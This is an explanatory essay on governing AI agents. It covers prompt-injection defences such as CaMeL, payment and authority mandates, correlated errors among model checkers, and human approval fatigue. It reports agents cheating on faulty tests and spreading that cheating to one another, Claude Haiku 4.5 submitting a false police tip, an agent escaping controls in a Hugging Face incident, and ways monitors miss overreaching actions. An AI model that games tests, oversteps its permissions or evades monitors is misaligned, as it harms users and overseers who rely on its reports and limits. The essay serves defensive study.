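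### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines everyday tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat applications with prompt injection attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the original results, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller give its completion rate as 67%.

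Later comparisons found similar security for CaMeL but different levels of usefulness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists results for CaMeL with two models, which differed mainly in the share of tasks completed. Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the application. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three applications and 1.4% in travel.

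Two other groups ran CaMeL and found it less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL blocked every attack on a simulated bank's customers but completed 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as with its rules switched off. Both groups were presenting rival systems, and neither used CaMeL in quite its original setting, so these figures may understate what its developers could achieve.

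The newer systems get more work done. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks and stopped nearly every attack. Garby and colleagues' agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent also has a computer-checked proof that its labels follow data correctly. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking, so The Next Web goes too far in crediting CaMeL with "provable security".

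Another improvement lets the agent read some data before it decides what to do next. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its program in stages. Before each stage runs, software checks that the program uses only permitted operations. Once part of the agent has read untrusted text, that part can no longer take actions that the text's source should not influence. With its rules enforced, this system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

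In the ordinary version of their test, the models resisted all 105 attacks even without rules. That is good evidence that models have improved, but it made the test useless for judging the rules. Attackers also improve, and Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. They therefore simulated the worst case by forcing any part of the agent that read a hostile instruction to obey it. They ran 735 attacks on each model:

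| Model | Attacks that succeeded without rules | Attacks that succeeded with rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

The rules stopped every attack but cut the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. Many legitimate tasks involve acting on something a stranger wrote, and a rule based on where the data came from doesn't distinguish these tasks from attacks.

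A high security score doesn't always show that the rules are good. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the banking test's 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan for the user's task never included the action the attacker wanted. Fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat those attacks, so only the other 47 combinations really tested the rules.

Rules can also be less of a burden than asking a person to approve each risky action, because software doesn't have to interrupt anyone when it can determine that an action is safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the tasks that an agent finishes without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that didn't track its data finished 24.3% of tasks this way. An earlier tracking system, FIDES, raised this to 50.1%, and the paper's own system, Prudentia, raised it to 59.1%.

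Somebody still has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They also note that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, which adds cost and delay. They suggest matching the strictness of the checks to the possible harm. Reading public information would need only a basic check, moving a user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need the full set of checks. For the refund agent, this could mean paying small refunds to known cards at once and holding the rest.

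### Rules that held when the agents changed

CaMeL's results suggest that software outside a model can provide much the same protection whichever model it surrounds. *Where Reliability Lives* tests this idea more directly in a simulated settlement, where five agents draw water, dig ore and haul goods. A central ledger compares everything they try to do with the actual state of the world and accepts or refuses it. The researchers fixed five rules in advance:

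- There is only one accepted history.
- The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a reason.
- The record alone is enough to recover the agents' duties.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

In one experiment, removing the filter on what the agents remembered cut the average number of accepted acts in a simulated week from 16.7 to 5.7. In another, replacing the original agents with copies of a language model raised the weekly number from 16–18 to 321–429. All five rules held throughout both experiments, despite the large changes in output.

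The language-model agents claimed 2,581 times that they had completed a duty, and every claim was true, so the experiment didn't show whether the ledger would reject a false one. The evidence that the ledger blocks invalid acts is much stronger. When the researchers falsely told the original agents that a load of goods existed, the agents tried 5,455 times to act on this information, and the ledger refused every attempt.

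Those refusals protected the record but did not stop the agents from wasting time. Each group that believed the false information wasted about 900 attempts in a week, while agents set to distrust its source wasted none. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the original agents tried about 41 times per run to use it anyway, while the language-model agents gave up after one to three attempts. Similarly, a shop with a good monitor and a poor agent could avoid wrong payments but still leave its customers waiting all day.

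The study covers one simulated world and one language model, and some conditions had only three runs. More importantly, no agent had any incentive to look for a way round the ledger. The results therefore show that the rules can hold when agents are confused or incompetent, but provide little evidence about whether they would hold against a capable agent that is trying to escape them, as OpenAI's agent did in the Hugging Face incident.

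### Harms that permission rules cannot recognise

A monitor can check who made a request, which tool it uses, how much money it involves and where the data came from, but not whether the coat was already torn when it arrived. If the agent refunds $60 to a customer who damaged the coat at home, the request looks exactly like a legitimate one. Most of the refund agent's ordinary errors are probably of this kind.

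In the two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The file contained a fraudulent request, and the agent paid it as instructed. A rule against payments based on files would have prevented both attacks, but also kept the agent from paying genuine bills. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case in their own tests and treated it as outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent.

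Bad advice is even harder to catch, because an agent that only answers a question may not call a tool at all. Air Canada's chatbot caused harm by giving a customer wrong information. A company can restrict its agent to quoting the written policy, which prevents invented promises, but the agent may quote the wrong paragraph, and customers with unusual questions will get no useful answer. A bank can limit an investment agent to a list of approved funds, but the agent can still recommend one that is far too risky for a retired client.

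Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable on their own. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. The refund agent might give a customer a discount, a partial refund and free replacement parts, all within its limits, and end up selling the coat for less than it cost. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier actions can block such a combination, but only after somebody has thought of it and written a rule against it.

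## Defining what the system has been asked to do

A refund can pass every check at the gateway and still be one the shop didn't want. Suppose a customer threatens to post a bad review, and the agent refunds them $40 to calm them down. The order is real, the amount is below the cap, and the money goes to the right card, so the agent has the authority to make the payment. But the payment is outside the agent's mandate, because the shop asked it to refund only returns that meet the shop's terms.

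### The false tip in Philadelphia

Something similar happened on July 18, 2026, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form, saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

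The website accepts tips from the public, so the model didn't need to break in. The model could submit forms on live websites, which was far more access than it needed to practise on example tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the known cases had minimal impact.

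The instruction was also part of the problem, because a literal reading of "carry out an example task on this page" could include sending the form. According to a summary by the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. But Anthropic also points out that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it doesn't rely on clear instructions alone. It limited the model's authority by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring, and it is trying to improve its models by changing how it trains them.

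### A mandate for the refund agent

A usable mandate states who grants it, for whom the agent acts, what the task is for, what limits apply and how long the permission lasts. It also states whether the agent may pass work to others and how somebody can withdraw the permission. PAP, a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body behind many internet standards, adds what information the agent may disclose. The shop could write this mandate for its refund agent:

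| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Granted by | The head of customer service, who may approve refunds of up to $500 |
| On behalf of | The shop |
| Purpose | To refund customers whose returns meet the shop's published terms |
| Limits | At most $500 per refund and $75,000 a day; never more than the customer paid; only to the card used for the order; no promises beyond the published terms |
| Disclosure | Order details only to the customer who placed the order |
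| Doubtful cases | Hold the refund and ask an employee |
| Duration | Until January 31, unless the head of customer service renews it |
| Delegation | The agent may not pass the work to another agent |
| Withdrawal | The head of customer service or the manager on duty can end the mandate at any time; the gateway then refuses new refunds, and employees take over the waiting ones |

People can only delegate authority they have, so the head of customer service, who can't approve a $5,000 refund, can't authorize the agent to issue one. The agent acts for the shop, even though it talks to customers all day, so when a customer asks it to be generous, that is a request from the other party and not an instruction from its principal.

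The gateway can enforce the caps, the end date and the withdrawal, but it can't check whether a refund serves the stated purpose. The purpose is still worth writing down because it covers cases nobody listed in advance. An employee who reviews the $40 payment can see it was outside the mandate, although it broke none of the numerical limits.

The shop also has to decide what a blank part of the mandate means. Under PAP, an empty list of permitted actions permits nothing. If the shop forgets to fill in the list, the agent is unable to work rather than free to do anything, and somebody will soon notice the mistake.

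### Actual and apparent authority

Lawyers have dealt with these questions for centuries, but they use the word "authority" differently. In agency law, it means the permission a principal has given, so it corresponds to an AI agent's mandate rather than to what the agent's passwords let it access. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people with delegated power can use it for more purposes than they are allowed to.

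Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever is necessary or incidental to doing it. A clerk told to handle returns, for example, can open the parcels without asking. Apparent authority covers what outsiders reasonably believe the agent is allowed to do, based on something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop privately tells a clerk not to refund sale items, then puts the clerk behind a desk marked "Returns". If the clerk promises a customer a refund on a sale coat, the shop may have to honour the promise, because the customer had no way to know about the restriction.

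These rules don't apply directly to AI agents, at least for now. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt notes that the *Restatement* describes this as the position "at present", and that scholars disagree about whether it should change. One proposal is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows with a system's autonomy. Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar, objects that agency law stops being useful when AI systems become hardest to control. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so the law would presume that the AI system itself is responsible for them.

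### Kolt's comparison with human agents

Kolt leaves that dispute open and uses agency law, along with the economic theory of principals and agents, to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work to AI.

One problem is unequal information. A job applicant knows more about their own weaknesses than the employer does, and the employer may still struggle to judge their work after hiring them. Similarly, the shop can't easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose agent will handle its returns well, or afterwards whether it turned customers down fairly. The law requires human agents to tell their principals about important facts that they know or should know. It is unclear how to apply this duty to an AI agent, because researchers are still working out how to determine what information a model has and whether it reports that information accurately.

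Agents also need discretion. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise it. A human agent must interpret such an instruction reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to ask. However, an agent that asks about every refund saves the shop very little work.

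Loyalty requires human agents to act in their principals' interests, and Kolt considers how to hold AI agents to a similar standard. But loyalty to the user alone could harm other people. An agent that pursued only the shop's profits might turn down valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain. Kolt therefore wants agents to serve society's interests as well, and the refund mandate does this in a small way by holding the agent to the published terms.

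Principals usually manage these problems with incentives and monitoring, and Kolt doubts that either will work as well on AI. A bonus can encourage a clerk to be careful, but paying an AI agent may not change how it does a task. Training is the closest substitute and can change a model's behaviour, but the developer controls it. A shop that rents the model therefore can't use training the way an employer uses pay.

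Kolt worries that AI agents may be hard to monitor because they may act too quickly, on too large a scale and in ways that people find hard to understand. This seems right about stopping an agent in time, but agents are in one respect easier to monitor than people, because software can record everything an agent does, whereas no employer has a complete record of a clerk's day. Hugging Face reconstructed what the intruding agent had done, although only after the break-in.

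### How a customer signs a mandate for a purchase

When an AI agent tries to buy something, the merchant can't see what the agent's principal has allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and let others check who approved a document and whether anyone has changed it since.

AP2 uses two mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. A customer can either sign both after seeing the final order or sign "open" mandates, which let the agent complete the purchase later within set limits. An example in *Agent Authorization*, part of AP2's documentation, lets an agent buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop within an hour.

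Suppose a customer wants their own shopping agent to buy a $60 coat if it comes back into stock this week. Under the main specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the purchase would work as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates. They name the coat and the shop, set a maximum price of $60, and expire at the end of the week.
2. Ordinary software, which can't be a language model, shows the drafts to the customer. If the customer agrees, it has the mandates signed with the customer's digital credential or with a key held by the company that provides the agent. The mandates include the agent's own public key, so another agent can't use them.
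3. When the coat is available, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout document that lists the items and the price.
4. The agent creates two "closed" mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the checkout document, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
5. The company that holds the customer's card details checks the payment mandates against the customer's limits, then releases a credential to pay for the coat.
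6. The shop checks the signatures on the checkout mandates, compares the hash with the document it sent, and tests the purchase against each of the customer's limits. If it doesn't recognise a limit, it has to refuse. Its payment processor also checks that the credential is for this purchase.
7. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

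All the checks have to run in deterministic software, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to the agent.

One safeguard in AP2 still relies on the agent to follow the rules. The agent may not present another open mandate unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the previous one. This is meant to stop the agent from buying two coats when it has permission to buy one. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the company that holds the card details would be wise to keep its own count of purchases.

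If the customer later complains that they wanted a black coat and got a brown one, an investigator can collect the mandates and receipts, check the signatures and recompute the hash from the checkout document. This establishes what the customer approved and what the shop offered. If the customer's signed limits specified black, the shop should have refused the order. If the limits left the colour open, the agent stayed within its mandate. AP2 doesn't set rules for resolving the dispute or for how long anyone must keep the evidence.

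AP2 is still changing. Its published specification is version 0.2, and the mandates in this version differ from those described for version 0.1, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, a tool that checks agents' payments. According to the same documentation, AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

There are some signs of adoption, though they don't show how many shops accept the mandates. FARIGATE has implemented version 0.2, and *AP2 Mandates* explains how to use the mandates within the Universal Commerce Protocol, a wider standard for shopping by agents. AP2 includes an error message for merchants that don't support mandates, and the customer can then use an ordinary checkout. AP2 covers only payments for purchases, so the refund agent couldn't use it as it stands, although *Agent Authorization* suggests the same model could apply to other actions.

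### Passing a mandate on and identifying the agent

AP2 doesn't yet cover cases where a shopping agent hands part of its task to another agent. PAP would cryptographically link each agent's mandate to the one above it. A shop dealing with the last agent could then trace that agent's permission back to the person who first gave it.

Outsiders also need to know which agent they are dealing with. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's warning that agents "may end up like space junk", still active after people have forgotten who launched them. An identifier could link each agent to a responsible person or company. A register could list these identifiers with contact details and show whether an agent's permission is still valid. If Anthropic's software had attached an identifier to the false tip, and the police website had checked for one, the police could have learned in July where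 the tip came from.

A register isn't always necessary for checking identity. Under AAP, another IETF (2026) draft, the company that issues an agent's identity token signs it, and anyone can verify the signature without contacting a register. The agent's identity comes from the verified token and never from what the agent writes about itself. Verification would work even when a register is offline, and no central operator would learn about every transaction. However, a signature remains valid after somebody withdraws the permission. AAP limits this problem by making permissions short-lived, so an agent can't use a ten-minute permission for more than ten minutes after its withdrawal.

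Identifiers also raise a privacy problem, because a permanent one would let shops link all of a person's purchases. PAP creates a new identifier for each session and then discards it, but this makes it harder to recognise an agent that caused trouble before. As a compromise, the register could list the companies responsible for agents instead of the agents themselves. AAP and PAP are proposals, not internet standards.

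### What signatures cannot fix

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer had the right to give permission, or that the document is true. APS, another IETF (2026) draft, proposes signed receipts for agents' actions and treats these as separate questions. A former employee of the shop who still has a working key can sign a technically valid mandate without having the right to grant it. A warehouse can sign a receipt for a returned coat when the parcel was empty.

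Signatures also don't make instructions clearer. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The user's signature on the request would not have prevented this. A spending limit or a list of approved grocery shops would have, but only if someone had thought to add it. Shavit and colleagues point out that the developer could also have prevented the purchase by building a more reliable model, the deployer by requiring approval, or the airline by asking for a person's consent.

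Having the customer approve the draft mandate helps, but the shopping agent writes it. If the customer asks for a black coat and the agent leaves out the colour, the customer may sign without noticing. The signed record would then support the shop in a dispute. To settle it fairly, an investigator would also need the original conversation, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent turns that conversation into a mandate.

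Some clear and valid mandates are dangerous. A fraudster might trick an employee into approving a large payment, and an agent that follows every authorised instruction would send it at once. The draft *Agent Governance Protocol* from the banking standards group BIAN describes an agent that always agrees as "a high-speed liability". BIAN wants agents to operate under fixed rules that can block such a payment.

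An agent can also carry out a good mandate badly. If the refund agent accepts a false claim from the customer who damaged a coat at home, it can produce a correctly signed record of a refund the shop never owed. The record makes it easier to establish who authorised the agent and what it did, but somebody still has to judge whether the customer was entitled to the money.

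## Checks by other models and by people

A second AI model, an employee, or both could check each refund before the shop pays it. The refund agent makes ten errors a day, so a check that misses 10% of them lets one through each day. If a second check also misses 10%, and its misses are independent of the first check's, the two together let through one error every ten days.

Checks are seldom that independent, because the errors one check misses are often in confusing cases that the other could easily miss too. If the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, 0.5 errors a day get through, five times as many as with independent checks. The shop might not notice this if it tested each check separately, because each may still miss only 10% of errors.

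Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors jointly miss 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the checks are independent, ρ is 0 and they jointly miss 1% of errors. The shop's overlapping checks jointly miss 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. At a correlation of 1, both checks miss exactly the same errors, so the second catches nothing that the first missed.

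### Common-cause failure

Suppose a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, so the shop's records show that a coat has been returned when it hasn't. The refund agent reads the record and approves the refund. Every check that relies on the same record will approve it too, no matter how many checks the shop adds or who built them. An employee who opens the parcel would catch the mistake.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* adds that the failures must happen close enough in time to make it uncertain whether the components can do their job, and that something must link the components to the cause, as the shared record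 does in the shop.

The commission also counts components that have not failed yet but would have if the plant had needed them. The shop's checks could be in that state for years if none of them can recognise a certain kind of severe error, and nobody would know until the error occurred.

### Twenty-seven programs with some of the same mistakes

One way to avoid common causes of failure is to have several teams write the same program separately. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

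Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran all the programs on a million test cases and checked the results against a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

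The students had misunderstood some of the same things. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared some of the failures.

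Voting is still useful. A single program failed in about 700 of the million tests on average, while the published counts imply that two or more of three randomly chosen programs would fail together in only about 37. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one. Somebody who assumed independence would therefore have been right to use three programs but would have greatly overestimated their safety.

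The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the failure rates the most critical systems require, for much the same reason that nobody can test a plane for 3 billion hours.

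The main practical objection to writing several versions of a program used to be cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. Whether that helps depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

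### How often different models make the same error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model that judges other models' answers will therefore mark some wrong answers as right because it would have made the same mistake.

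A bigger panel doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The panel did no better than its best member. People also share errors, but less so, and the comparable figures for human raters were 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The task somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the models disagreed with it about a third of the time.

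The form of the question also matters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on open-ended mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330. That is more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models, so even a careful study of pairs can make a large panel look safer than it is. At least one of 52 models answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly, perhaps partly because some models will pick the right option by luck. When Chen asked questions from the same set without listing the options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them.

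Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different companies does little to prevent shared errors. They tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

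The shop's two checks each miss 10% of errors. By the formula, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each check's miss rate at the original correlation reduces it to 2.0%. The shop should therefore choose accurate checks first and consider their model family second.

None of these tests involved refunds, so the shop would have to measure its own checks. It could slip known wrong refunds into the queue and count how many get past both checks. Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. The shop asks each model separately whether a refund meets the terms and whether it breaks them. If a model answers yes to both questions, it must be wrong about one. When two models do this on the same refund, the shop has found a shared error. The method misses every case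 where both models are wrong but consistent.

### Giving each check different information

A further way to make checks differ is to control what each of them can see. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that human institutions do not rely on everyone being trustworthy. They separate duties, so that auditors check accounts that somebody else prepared and reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Waites built a system for writing documents on the same principle, with three main roles:

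| Role | Job | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Writes the draft | The task, the source documents and feedback on earlier drafts |
| Corroborator | Checks the draft's claims against the sources | The draft and the source documents |
| Critic | Judges the argument and whether the draft does what the task asks | The draft and the task, but not the source documents |

The Critic can't open the sources because the software gives it no function for doing so, whereas a human reviewer might look at information they are supposed to ignore. If the Corroborator finds an unsupported claim, the draft goes back to the Composer. Otherwise the Critic scores the draft out of 100, and the Composer has to revise any draft that scores below 85.

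Waites ran 474 tasks, and the system completed 69% of them. The Corroborator classed 52% of the 733 documents it reviewed as fabricated, meaning they contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 tasks that went through full rounds of scoring, the Critic's score rose by an average of 79% from the first draft to the last. In one case, the system had to write a literature review from only a list of search results. The Composer at first invented themes, but after several rejections it refused to make anything up and proposed alternatives.

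These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A coin toss would also produce the nearly even split between fabricated and supported documents that Waites takes as a sign of real quality control. The 79% comes from the system's own Critic, and since a task finishes only when the score reaches 85, some improvement is built in. The study had no controlled comparison, for instance with a single model that sees everything, so the results can't show that separating the roles caused the improvement. All the agents used models from one family, Claude 4.5, and a person supervised the work throughout.

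Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives somewhat better evidence for withholding information. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode uses a separate model to approve or block its riskier actions. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including this material, the model got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Hiding the user's messages as well made it miss fewer dangerous actions, but also made it block things that users had plainly asked for.

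The same system shows that adding a second check can let more overreaching actions through. A quick filter screens each risky action, and a slower check reviews only the ones it flags. On ordinary work, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the slower check can approve actions the filter flagged but doesn't review those it let pass. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases. The shop can reduce wrong refunds by letting either check stop a payment, but reducing delays as well would mean accepting some extra errors.

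### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in Waites's system improved their work by reading one another's comments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents can also learn to cheat this way. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each programming task included a faulty automated test that an honest solution would fail. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

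When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated if the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, and 4% cheated if it contained only honest work. Agents seem to have treated the acceptance as permission. Adding a note that an audit had since reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

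A good check did not fully prevent cheating in one experiment. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". The number of errors that reach a check can therefore vary in a system of many agents. If one accepted shortcut makes cheating more than ten times as common, a check that misses the same share of cheats will let more than ten times as many through.

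Architectural remedies include hiding rejected work from other agents and starting each task with a fresh agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record and 39% for new agents that took over with only written notes. Warnings from honest agents also helped if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning, 12 did, and after two, only 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

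The choice of model made an even bigger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This is good evidence that a better-behaved model can prevent a failure that a strict reviewer doesn't. The ranking of models may not hold in other settings, though, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so it isn't clear how often models copy cheats in ordinary use.

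### What a human reviewer can catch

An employee is an attractive second check because they don't share a language model's training. For the check to work, the employee needs time to examine each refund, knowledge of the shop's terms, and enough information to judge the request, including the customer's message and photographs as well as the agent's summary. They also need to be able to refuse a refund without getting into trouble for holding up the queue.

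The first limit on human review is time. One person who approves all 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If a careful review takes five minutes, that person can do about 100 a day, so the shop would need more than ten reviewers to check them all.

People who have to approve a long series of requests tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the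 same commands.

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 that the automated check missed. The testers' misses were only weakly correlated with the software's, but even an independent check adds little if it misses most errors.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was making the automated check the default in its product. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and might have been more careful with their employer's data. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. But users chose which mode to work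 in, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Automation bias and approval fatigue may both affect the results of these studies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes despite evidence against it. Approval fatigue means that people stop paying attention after too many requests. The drop from 17% to 5% looks more like fatigue, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two. An organization can reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often, but someone who trusts the agent too much may approve a single important request just as readily.

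People object more readily when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though many of those rejections may be over taste rather than danger. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. Too many requests can also lead people to stop checking. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission requests or told the software to stop asking about a whole class of commands.

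### The moral crumple zone

If an employee approves a wrong refund, the shop may blame the employee, even if they had 29 seconds to decide and saw only the agent's summary. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who designed and ran it.

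Elish's main example is Three Mile Island. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that this made the accident much worse. But managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Newspapers nevertheless reported that human error was the main cause, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

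Self-driving cars can put people in the same position. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, was facing possible criminal charges when Elish was writing. People who were not in the car had at least as much influence over what it did.

Removing all responsibility from reviewers would be a mistake too, since they would have even less reason to read what they approve. The shop can hold employees responsible for the decisions they had the time and information to make, and managers responsible for how many decisions they assign. A legal requirement for human oversight does little good if the person overseeing the system has no real control.

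### Which refunds a person should see

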